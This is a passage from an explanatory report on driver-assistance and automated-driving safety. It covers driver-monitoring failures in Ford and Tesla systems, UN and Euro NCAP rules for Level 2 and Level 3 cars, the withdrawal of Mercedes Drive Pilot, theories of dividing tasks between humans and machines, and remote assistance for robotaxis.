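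Ford also says BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", and points to more than half a billion miles of use. But the dispute is about whether drivers do pay attention. The mileage means little without a reliable count of crashes, which Ford doesn't have. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

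### What drivers learn from alerts

The month-long Tesla study shows how people adapt to monitoring. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage alerts rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, while alerts that escalated beyond the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

Drivers seem to have learned the timing of the alerts. They kept their hands off the wheel and looked away from the road more, but responded before the alerts became unpleasant. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Drivers put their hands back about as quickly as before, within about 3 seconds, but took them off again about a second sooner after the alert ended.

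The first-stage alerts also drew drivers' eyes to the screen that displayed them. Drivers looked at the road or the mirrors 77 percent of the time before an alert and 56 percent of the time during it.

Mueller and colleagues see some cause for hope, because if people learn a system's limits this quickly, stricter limits might teach them better habits. The lockouts offer some support, since only one of the month's 16 happened in the last week. But a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline may be weak evidence about anyone else. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which took part in the study, stresses the drawback of such quick learning. In The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), he says that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do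 exactly that.

The study had no comparison group driving without alerts, so it can't show whether the alerts made drivers more attentive. It also covers only the first month of use and mainly the seconds around each alert. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* found that the attention of drivers using a Volvo system, like that of Tesla drivers, drifted away from the road. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* repeated that work with 29 people. In the second half of the month, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with the automation on than with it off. One of the three groups was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

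Both systems inferred attention from the steering wheel, so the results do not show how people adapt to a camera. A knee on the wheel is less likely to pass a camera check, but the San Antonio case suggests that a driver can fall into a similar rhythm with quick glances.

### Ratings and a recall

IIHS began rating the safeguards of Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-sized block in the driver's hand, and whether a weight hung on the steering wheel registers as a hand. In the first round, 11 of 14 systems rated poor and none rated good. The NTSB notes that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both judged BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, but this is modest praise given how poorly most systems rated. The ratings do not measure how many crashes the safeguards prevent.

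Tesla made the largest attempt to improve driver monitoring in cars already on the road. In December 2023, after an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made alerts more prominent and added further checks on the driver. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. These crashes show that the update didn't fully solve the problem, though it may have prevented others.

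### What the rules require

The strictest published criteria that the NTSB compares with Ford's system come from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers.

| | Fords in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
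| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Recorded as a look at the road | Detected as phone use |

With a 3-second limit, the last alert in San Antonio would have come at least 2 seconds earlier, 10 seconds or more before impact. Counting repeated glances might have triggered another alert, depending on whether the driver looked at the road for 2 full seconds after the last alert. The camera's detailed record starts too late to show whether that happened.

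Even these criteria allow a lot of distraction. If looking at the road for 2 seconds resets the count to zero, a driver could look away for just under 10 seconds in several short glances, look at the road for 2 seconds and start again. The driver would then be looking elsewhere nearly four-fifths of the time.

Euro NCAP's criteria are voluntary, and a carmaker that can do without a top rating can ignore them. European Union law requires a distraction warning that monitors gaze, in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warning must work in manual driving as well as with partial automation.

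UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, is specific to Level 2 systems. It applies in the EU, Japan and other countries that use UN vehicle rules. Cars approved under it must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate their warnings if not, and come to a safe stop if the driver does not respond.

The United States does not apply UN vehicle rules, and it had no federal standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported in March 2026. The NTSB had called for one in 2020. NHTSA has since researched the subject, and it presented early results in November 2025.

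The NTSB now wants the regulator to require driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car. The systems would have to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away as brief as possible. The board made the same three requests to Ford. NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days, but the board cannot enforce its recommendations.

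NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. It began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which must come before any decision on a recall. The analysis covers 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. In June 2025, the agency told Ford that it knew of four frontal collisions, two of them fatal (NHTSA, 2025). It has also been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a Level 2 system. Such investigations can correct one manufacturer's design after people have been hurt, whereas a standard would apply to every new car in advance.

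### Gaze and readiness

The main objection to monitoring drivers with cameras is that a camera can verify where drivers are looking but not whether they are ready to act. Some of the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track had been watching the road. A driver who is daydreaming, or who sees the van and expects the car to brake, looks the same to a camera as one who is about to intervene.

In WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026), engineering professor Missy Cummings argues that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too. That is plausible, but the test-track drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed no less often than those who didn't have to.

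Supporters can reply that better gaze still prevents some crashes. A driver who never sees the van cannot brake for it, and the San Antonio driver might well have stopped after one proper look. Both sides can be right, as a simple calculation shows. Let a be the share of time that the driver is looking away, and q the chance that a driver who is looking at the road still fails to act. If drivers who are looking away always miss the hazard, the overall chance of a miss is

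m = a + (1 − a) × q.

Suppose q is 10 percent and the driver looks away 30 percent of the time. If monitoring cuts the time spent looking away to 10 percent, m falls from 37 percent to 19 percent. But even perfect gaze monitoring cannot bring m below 10 percent, because it does not change q.

The real gain is probably smaller, because a driver who is looking away may still look back in time. A driver who looks up only to silence a chime may also be less ready to act than one who looks up to check the traffic, in which case q rises as a falls. Longer resets such as Euro NCAP's make token glances less useful, but they don't ensure that the driver is thinking about the road.

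The NTSB accepts much of this. It calls monitoring only one approach and considers it better to design automation that keeps drivers involved. One example is steering that lets the driver make small corrections without switching the system off. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Their answers may differ from what they do on the road.

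### Who gets the blame

In both Ford crashes, the statement of probable cause begins with the driver's failure to respond. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 the case was still awaiting a trial date, WTOP News reported. Someone who drives drunk at 45 km/h over the limit is at fault whether or not the car has automation.

The San Antonio crash is harder to judge. The police found no sign of intoxication, and the driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The camera footage shows otherwise, but the car's monitoring system also classed him as attentive at the moment of the crash. He had ignored the purpose of two alerts and could have braked at any time. He was also supervising automation, which people predictably do badly, and the monitoring system counted a glance of a fifth of a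 second as watching the road.

A Level 2 driver keeps full responsibility for the car while handing over most of the actions that keep an ordinary driver involved. It can be fair to hold a particular driver responsible, but doing so is a weak way to prevent the next crash because, as the NTSB acknowledges, telling drivers to stay engaged has only a limited effect. It also shifts attention away from Ford, which alone can change how long a driver must look up before the monitoring system counts it as a look.

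## Letting the driver look away and giving longer notice

Driver monitoring is meant to keep people supervising the automation, which they do badly. Under conditional automation (Level 3), drivers don't have to supervise and may look away until the car issues a takeover request. They should also get more notice before taking over, usually about ten seconds.

The car then has to deal with the broken-down van by itself. In the earlier model, m was the chance that the driver misses a needed intervention. With a Level 3 system, m is close to 100 percent for any hazard that comes without a takeover request, because the driver doesn't have to watch the road. The system is safe only if its failures to handle such hazards are extremely rare.

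### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for these cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's help. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amended version, which took effect in January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

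Drivers can switch the system on only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. At any speed the system is allowed to drive, it must be able to stop the car behind a stationary vehicle. The Ford system in the San Antonio crash could not have met this requirement at motorway speed.

Suppose the driver is watching a film on the car's screen as the car approaches the end of the motorway. The car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or a vibration, and stops the film. It keeps driving, though it may slow down. Within 4 seconds of the request, it must strengthen the warning and include a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still has not taken over, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds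 after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

The car must wait at least ten seconds after issuing the request before it begins to stop, but the driver may reach a hazard sooner than that. If a limit is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point. If the problem is unforeseeable, such as a load that has fallen off a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects it. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately.

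The car also has to handle emergencies itself. When gentle or moderate braking can no longer prevent a collision, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, and afterwards it carries on driving. In the simulator study by Gold and colleagues, the driver had to handle the emergency.

The driver has to remain available. The car issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also check for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. A car that uses these limits in full could drive for 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) after its driver falls asleep before it begins to stop, covering nearly two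 kilometres at 130 km/h.

The driver can take over by steering, or by braking while holding the wheel. After the car requests a takeover, holding the wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors is enough. The car must not then switch to a lesser system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This restriction removes one source of mode errors.

### Why low speeds and simple roads are easier

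To give ten seconds' notice and then stop before a known limit, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

10v + v²/(2 × 4),

if it keeps its speed for the ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The table compares this distance with the forward detection range that the regulation requires.

| Speed | Distance for notice and stopping | Required detection range | Time to reach a stationary object at that range |
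|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 201 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 95 km/h | 351 m | 83 m | 3.1 s |
| 130 km/h | 524 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

The required sensor range is long enough for the car to stop by itself, but even twice that range would not give the driver ten seconds' notice. The car therefore needs other sources of information about where it will reach its limits. A map can show where the motorway ends, and a weather service can warn of heavy rain, but neither can reveal cargo that has fallen onto the road or markings that have just worn away.

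Carmakers can make such surprises less frequent by restricting the system to mapped motorways in good weather. Low speeds shorten every distance in the table. They also allow simpler equipment, because above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, which requires sensors covering the sides and rear.

### The rise and withdrawal of Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz, for example, launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Drivers could use their phones but, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026), had to be ready to take over within ten seconds.

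S&P Global (2026) describes the drawbacks of this first generation of Level 3 systems. They needed lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), radar, cameras, powerful computers and weather data, and cost €6,000 to €7,000. Yet they worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, and regularly switched off. Even 95 km/h is slow on a motorway where the recommended speed is 130 km/h. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* explains that too few customers found this attractive.

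Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class in January 2026, and electrive reported that the revised electric EQS, planned for October, would not have it either. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can also drive on city streets, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch it all the time.

### Where Level 3 stands at the end of 2026

BMW also decided to drop its Level 3 system with the 2026 revision of the 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025, according to S&P Global. Europe therefore has rules for Level 3 cars at 130 km/h but hardly any such cars on sale. National law is another obstacle. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to the regulation, but S&P Global reports that few countries have adopted the 130 km/h rules into national law, giving Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as examples.

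Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system available to drivers in the United States, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. WardsAuto reported that it worked at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) in California and Nevada, and InsideEVs put the subscription at $2,500 a year. Consumer Reports says it is not currently offered on the S-Class.

China is slowly moving in the other direction. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models for public roads, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. They are part of a pilot on designated roads, at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. Other carmakers are still testing. Volkswagen has a test permit in Hefei and aims for deliveries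 in 2027 (Lambert (2026), *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). BYD announced on 2 December 2026 that it had a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, but one of its executives expects sales no earlier than 2028 (TechNode (2026), *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*).

The first Level 3 car appeared in Japan in March 2021, when Honda began leasing 100 Legend saloons that could drive themselves in motorway traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. Honda has since stopped making the Legend, and no successor with Level 3 seems to have gone on sale in Japan.

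Regulators are preparing for more such cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, which require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A Chinese standard with a similar requirement becomes mandatory in July 2027. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, it also sets rules for when and how a car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

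### The case for skipping Level 3

Google gave up on handovers long before any of these cars went on sale. In autumn 2012 it lent automated Lexus cars to employees who did not work on the project, for the motorway part of their commute. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over, and they knew that cameras were recording them. In a progress report published in October 2015, Google described one man who turned round at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) to look on the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, said in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. Within days of seeing a recording of a sleeping employee, Google decided to build only cars that never need a person to take over.

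Ford and Volvo later said that they would skip Level 3 too. One argument for doing so is that a car that can bring itself to safety whenever it reaches a limit does not need a driver on standby, while the safety of a car that cannot do this depends on someone who has stopped paying attention and may not respond in time.

Google's test is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the employees were supposed to watch the road, as a Level 2 driver must. Their behaviour is a reason not to rely on drivers' supervision, and Level 3 cars are built to avoid relying on it. The employee who fell asleep is more relevant, because a Level 3 driver has to stay awake, but Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is awake and to stop if the driver does not respond.

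Makers of Level 3 cars can also reject the dilemma. A car may be able to stop safely enough in most places even if it cannot finish the journey. If a driver takes over at the end of the motorway, the car can continue instead of stopping there. The driver is then needed mainly to avoid stops, and an occasional slow response does not have to cause a crash.

The withdrawals do not settle the question. S&P Global attributes them to high costs, weak demand, limited usefulness, slow regulation and the maker's liability while the system is driving. It does not mention drivers failing to take over, and describes the early systems as technically functional. BMW says it would return to Level 3 if that became profitable, and Mercedes also plans to return but has given no date. Ford changed its mind and announced in January 2026 that it would offer Level 3 in 2028, the same year General Motors had already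 announced for its own system. But slow driving on a few motorways provides little evidence about how well ordinary owners would take over at 130 km/h.

### What remains of the takeover problem

A minimal risk manoeuvre protects against a driver who does not respond, but not against one who responds badly. A driver who looks up, grabs the wheel and passes the car's gaze check may still not have noticed the motorcycle in the next lane. The car then hands over control, even though the driver may need much longer to steer steadily again. Emergency braking must stay available after the handover, but it cannot correct every mistake.

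The manoeuvre also does not help if the car fails to detect that it has reached a limit. Regulation 157 requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver, but the car cannot request a takeover for a situation it has not detected. This failure is still silent, and the driver, who is now allowed to look away, is less likely to notice it.

Even a successful manoeuvre can leave the car in a dangerous place. The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be the lane it is already in if it cannot change lanes or the hard shoulder is blocked. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore distinguish the fallback engineers designed from the one a car can achieve in a particular scene. A car designed to pull over may be unable to do so if the shoulder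 is blocked or it loses track of its exact position.

In a traffic jam, stopping in the lane is a fairly small danger, because the cars behind are already moving slowly. This is another reason the first Level 3 systems were limited to about 60 km/h. On a fast-moving motorway, the stopped car is an obstacle like the broken-down van in the earlier example, and the next car to arrive may be a Level 2 car whose driver is looking at a screen, as in San Antonio.

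Such stops could become common even if drivers rarely fail to respond. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 cars each cover 10,000 kilometres a year in Level 3 mode, with one takeover request every 100 kilometres. If drivers failed to answer one request in a thousand, the cars would perform 10,000 minimal risk manoeuvres a year, so it matters where they stop.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, from power failures to sudden ice, and point out that the place where it stops may not be safe. Moving the car again can also be dangerous. A damaged car might swerve into a faster lane while trying to reach the shoulder, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to pull away. In some cases, staying and moving are both unacceptably risky. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself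 on roads where it could not stop with acceptable risk, even if it can handle the driving there. For a Level 3 car, this could rule out stretches of motorway without a hard shoulder.

They also found that existing rules contain almost no detail about what should happen after the stop. A driverless car may need remote help, while a Level 3 car normally has someone on board who can drive it away. But if the car stopped because the driver fell ill, the driver may be unable to move it or even get out.

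## Dividing the task by what each side does well

In both partial and conditional automation, the car does the work while the driver stands by to take over. Task division instead leaves part of the work to the driver, ideally a part that people do well, so that neither side has to stand by for the other. The oldest guide to choosing that part comes from air traffic control.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which contains 11 statements, known as the Fitts list, about what people and machines each do better. Following the list literally would mean automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. The last column gives a rough judgement of how well each statement applies to driving.

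| Better in 1951 | Ability | Driving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Detecting very faint light or sound | Mostly machines, since radar and lidar work in the dark |
| Humans | Perceiving patterns | Machines in ordinary traffic, humans in odd scenes |
| Humans | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Humans |
| Humans | Storing a lot for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Machines for maps, humans for knowing what matters |
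| Humans | Reasoning from particular cases to general ones | Divided, since driving software now learns from examples |
| Humans | Exercising judgement | Humans, where rules conflict or do not fit |
| Machines | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely | Machines |
| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines |
| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it | Machines, though it matters little here |
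| Machines | Calculating and deducing | Machines |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | Machines, which can watch every side of the car |

Machines have kept all their advantages and gained some of the human ones. In a letter published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the robotaxi operator Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. They could hardly have done so without perceiving ordinary traffic very well.

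People still seem to handle unusual scenes better than automation does. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they kept entering active roadworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one incident, three of them drove into a closure on US Route 101. Most human drivers can work out from cones and parked machinery that a lane is closed, even in a layout they have never seen.

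Fitts and his co-authors expected their list to become outdated, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do (quoted in De Winter and Dodou, 2014). De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains which functions designers have automated, but concede that it omits motivation, fatigue, learning and much else. Their defence is modest, because a list that describes past choices well can still be a poor guide to dividing the driving task.

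### Two objections to comparing

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that people and machines are complementary and that comparing them is a mistake. To compare them, engineers have to describe the human's work in the terms used for machines. But once they can describe a task that precisely, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so the comparison leads them to replace the person.

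De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits humans with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as reasoning from particular cases to general ones. That reply is weaker now that driving software learns from examples. Jordan's prediction has also come true in robotaxis, which have no driver. His point is still useful for cars that keep a driver. A driver who knows that school has just finished and a car that can brake in a fraction of a second work better together than either does alone, and ranking them doesn't show how to combine them.

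Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a different objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title plays on a nickname for the list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so a designer cannot move a function from one to the other and leave everything else unchanged. Automating a function changes the human's remaining work and creates new tasks. With Level 2 steering, for example, the driver no longer turns the wheel but now has to check the car's steering, know whether the system is on and predict when it will fail.

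Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should stop asking who does what and ask how to make automation a good team player. De Winter and Dodou object that this does not help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function, and that such theories are hard to test. A designer still has to decide who steers, but that decision has to take account of the new tasks automation creates as well as steering itself.

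### Stages and levels

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the choice between human and machine with degrees of automation. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

For decisions they used a ten-point scale, unrelated to the SAE levels. At 1 the computer gives no help. At 4 it suggests one option, and at 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The step from 5 to 6 changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the person is asleep, a computer at 5 does nothing, while one at 6 acts once the time limit passes.

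Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed judging each design first by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors. This answers part of Dekker and Woods's objection, because the first check is how the automation changes the human's work.

The model's scale measures how much the machine does, so it can leave out work that the human has to duplicate. A Level 2 car is highly automated at all four stages, yet its driver must constantly repeat the first three mentally in case the car has missed something.

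### The argument for division and a test

The case for dividing the driving task can take this form:

1. Some parts of driving are separable, so that each side can do its own part without repeatedly handing it over.
2. People do some of these parts better, and machines do others better.
3. People respond badly to events that are rare, leave only seconds to act and come without a signal.
4. Someone who does a part regularly stays practised at it and informed about it.
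5. The machine does its own parts well enough that nobody has to watch it.

Therefore a division that keeps rare, fast and unprompted responses away from the human is safer than one in which the human supervises.

The first premise holds only roughly, because the layers of driving overlap. A driver who decides to pass a lorry has also decided something about speed. The third premise has the best evidence, including the Volvo test-track experiments. The fourth premise is plausible, but only if the driver's regular part in the task comes up often, and on a quiet motorway a driver may have nothing to decide for half an hour.

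The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. If the machine sometimes fails at its own part without signalling it, either somebody has to catch the failure, which people do badly, or every such failure goes uncorrected.

The argument yields a test for any proposed division. Does any part given to the human require a rare, fast and unprompted response?

A division fails the test only if all three conditions apply. Steering by hand passes because, although it demands fast, unprompted responses, it demands them constantly, which keeps the driver in practice. Passing is only a minimum requirement. A takeover request with 5 seconds' notice passes because it prompts the driver, yet drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator responded to one with rough and sometimes needless manoeuvres.

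### Three systems already on sale

| System | What the driver must catch | Rare | Fast | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control alone | A vehicle that the system ignores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lane centring with cruise control | The same, and steering errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated parking | A person or object that the sensors miss | Yes | Less so | Yes |

Adaptive cruise control, which carmakers have sold since the 1990s, fails the test even on its own. Some versions do not respond to stationary vehicles at motorway speed, as happened with the Ford in San Antonio, and drivers in a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues braked late when the system failed without warning.

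Systems that fail the test are not all equally dangerous. A driver who steers by hand has to watch the road and so spends little time looking away, but may still see the van and wait for the car to brake. Adding lane centring removes the steering that kept the driver's eyes on the road, while the driver still falsely expects the car to brake. By this reasoning, the second step of automation reduces the driver's attention more than the first, although the car's abilities seem to grow by about the same amount each time.

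Automated parking comes close to a good division of the task because the car moves so slowly. At 5 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops within about 1.6 metres, though a child closer than that is still in danger. The manoeuvre also takes about a minute or less, which is too short for the driver's vigilance to decline. Some remote parking systems improve the division further by moving the car only while the driver holds down a button, so that a lapse stops the car.

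### Conduct-by-Wire

Conduct-by-Wire, a research project at the Technical University of Darmstadt, split the driving task between the tactical and operational layers. The driver chooses manoeuvres, and the car carries them out. The university describes an interface with a touchpad and a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view through the windscreen.

A driver who wants to turn left at the next junction selects the turn, and the car steers, brakes and accelerates through it. The driver directs the journey through a series of commands, such as to follow the lane, change lanes or turn.

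At some points in a left turn, somebody has to decide whether to go on, for instance before crossing the path of oncoming traffic. The project called these decision points gates. Geyer (2013), in *Entwicklung und Evaluierung eines kooperativen Interaktionskonzepts an Entscheidungspunkten*, developed a way for driver and car to handle them together. The car passes a gate by itself if it can judge the situation. Otherwise it needs the driver's decision, and it slows down and stops before the gate if the driver doesn't give one.

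Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h asks the driver its question 100 metres before the gate. Braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it needs 32 metres to stop, so the driver has 4.9 seconds to answer before it begins to brake. A later answer causes a short delay. Failing to answer before a lane change matters even less, because the car stays in its lane. Asking for approval in this way is level 5 on the scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, at which the system acts only with approval.

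The published trial results are encouraging but limited. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (2014), which also presents a force-feedback concept called H-Mode, reports good system performance and acceptance in pilot studies. *User acceptance of cooperative maneuverbased driving* summarises three studies of whether drivers would accept this way of driving. Pilot studies can show that people understand and like an interface, but they are usually too small and short to show how often a driver would approve a turn without looking properly, or what happens after a year of use.

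Whether Conduct-by-Wire passes the test depends on who watches the car between gates. The questions at the gates pass, since they come with a prompt and have a safe default. But the title of Geyer's thesis describes the driving as "teilautomatisiert", or partially automated, which in German usage means that the driver must monitor the system. If that meaning applies here, the motorway driver from the earlier example still has to notice that the car has not detected the broken-down van. Frequent decisions might keep a driver's eyes on the road in a city, but a driver who stays in one motorway lane for an hour reaches few gates.

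Many Level 2 cars already use a limited version of the same idea: the driver taps the indicator and the car changes lanes. The driver chooses the manoeuvre and then has to supervise it. Giving drivers more decisions does not improve the division of the task if they still have to supervise the car.

The car may also need help because the driver has a better view. In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019) studied a car that relied on the driver's help to overtake because its sensors' range was too short past an obstruction. They concluded that cooperation can overcome such weaknesses, but that drivers should have support from a system that adapts to the situation.

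### A command that becomes unsafe halfway

Stopping is a safe default before a manoeuvre, but it may be the worst choice during one. For example, suppose a driver commands an overtake on a rural road, in a car doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) behind a 16-metre lorry doing 20. The 4-metre car starts 20 metres behind the lorry and has to finish 20 metres ahead of it, so it must gain 60 metres, which takes 12 seconds at a relative speed of 5 metres per second. If an oncoming car is also doing 25 metres per second, the road has to be clear for 600 metres at the start.

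After six seconds, when the car's front is 10 metres past the lorry's rear, an oncoming car appears from a side road 170 metres ahead. The table shows how much of that gap each response uses, excluding the time to steer back into the lane.

| Response | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at the same speed | 6.0 s | 300 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² and finish | 3.5 s | 188 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² and drop back behind the lorry | 3.2 s | 130 m |

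Only dropping back works, and the car has to start braking within about 0.7 seconds. If it handed the problem to the driver and the driver took 2.7 seconds, close to the average takeover time in experiments, the two cars would be 35 metres apart before anyone acted.

The car therefore needs the authority to abandon a manoeuvre that the driver has ordered. The driver decides whether to begin, but the car does more than execute that decision, because it has to decide many times a second whether to continue. This also creates a new task for the driver, of the kind that Dekker and Woods describe. If the car suddenly brakes in the oncoming lane, the driver has to understand at once that it is dropping back, and must not press the accelerator to finish the overtake.

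An instruction can also remain in force after the person giving it is hidden from view. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. A person stopped by an officer knows that the order still stands when a bus passes between them, but a machine that takes orders from humans needs an explicit rule for when each order expires.

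### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A robotaxi has no driver to share the work with, but its operator employs remote staff who can help. The car controls steering and speed throughout. When it meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a staff member, who looks at the camera images and answers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not monitor cars continuously, and the car can use or reject their suggestions. Waymo's letter describes a case in which a staff member suggested a route and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter its path.

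In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 such staff on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Rivers reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by late November.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven US operators how often their cars need help, and all of them declined to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's other figures, however, put an upper limit on the staff time per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars were providing over 400,000 rides a week, so the average was less than 1.8 minutes per ride. The time spent helping must be lower, because staff also wait between requests. But requests could still be frequent, since if each took ten seconds, there would be time for about ten per ride.

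For safety, what happens when help is late or wrong matters more than how often it is given, though the senator's office may be right to argue that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. Interiano writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless lorries, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a crawl before staff get involved. Conduct-by-Wire similarly stops the car at a gate if the driver doesn't respond.

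This also makes transmission delays less serious than in remote driving. The senator's office found that average one-way delays range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and it cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a delay of 300 milliseconds would make each of a remote driver's corrections 4 metres late. The same delay has almost no effect on advice to a stationary car, provided the car checks its surroundings again before moving.

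Some operators let their staff do more than give advice. According to Tesla's letter, its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour (3 km/h) or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). This is traded control, although at a speed that leaves time to react. Waymo has a tool for edging a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

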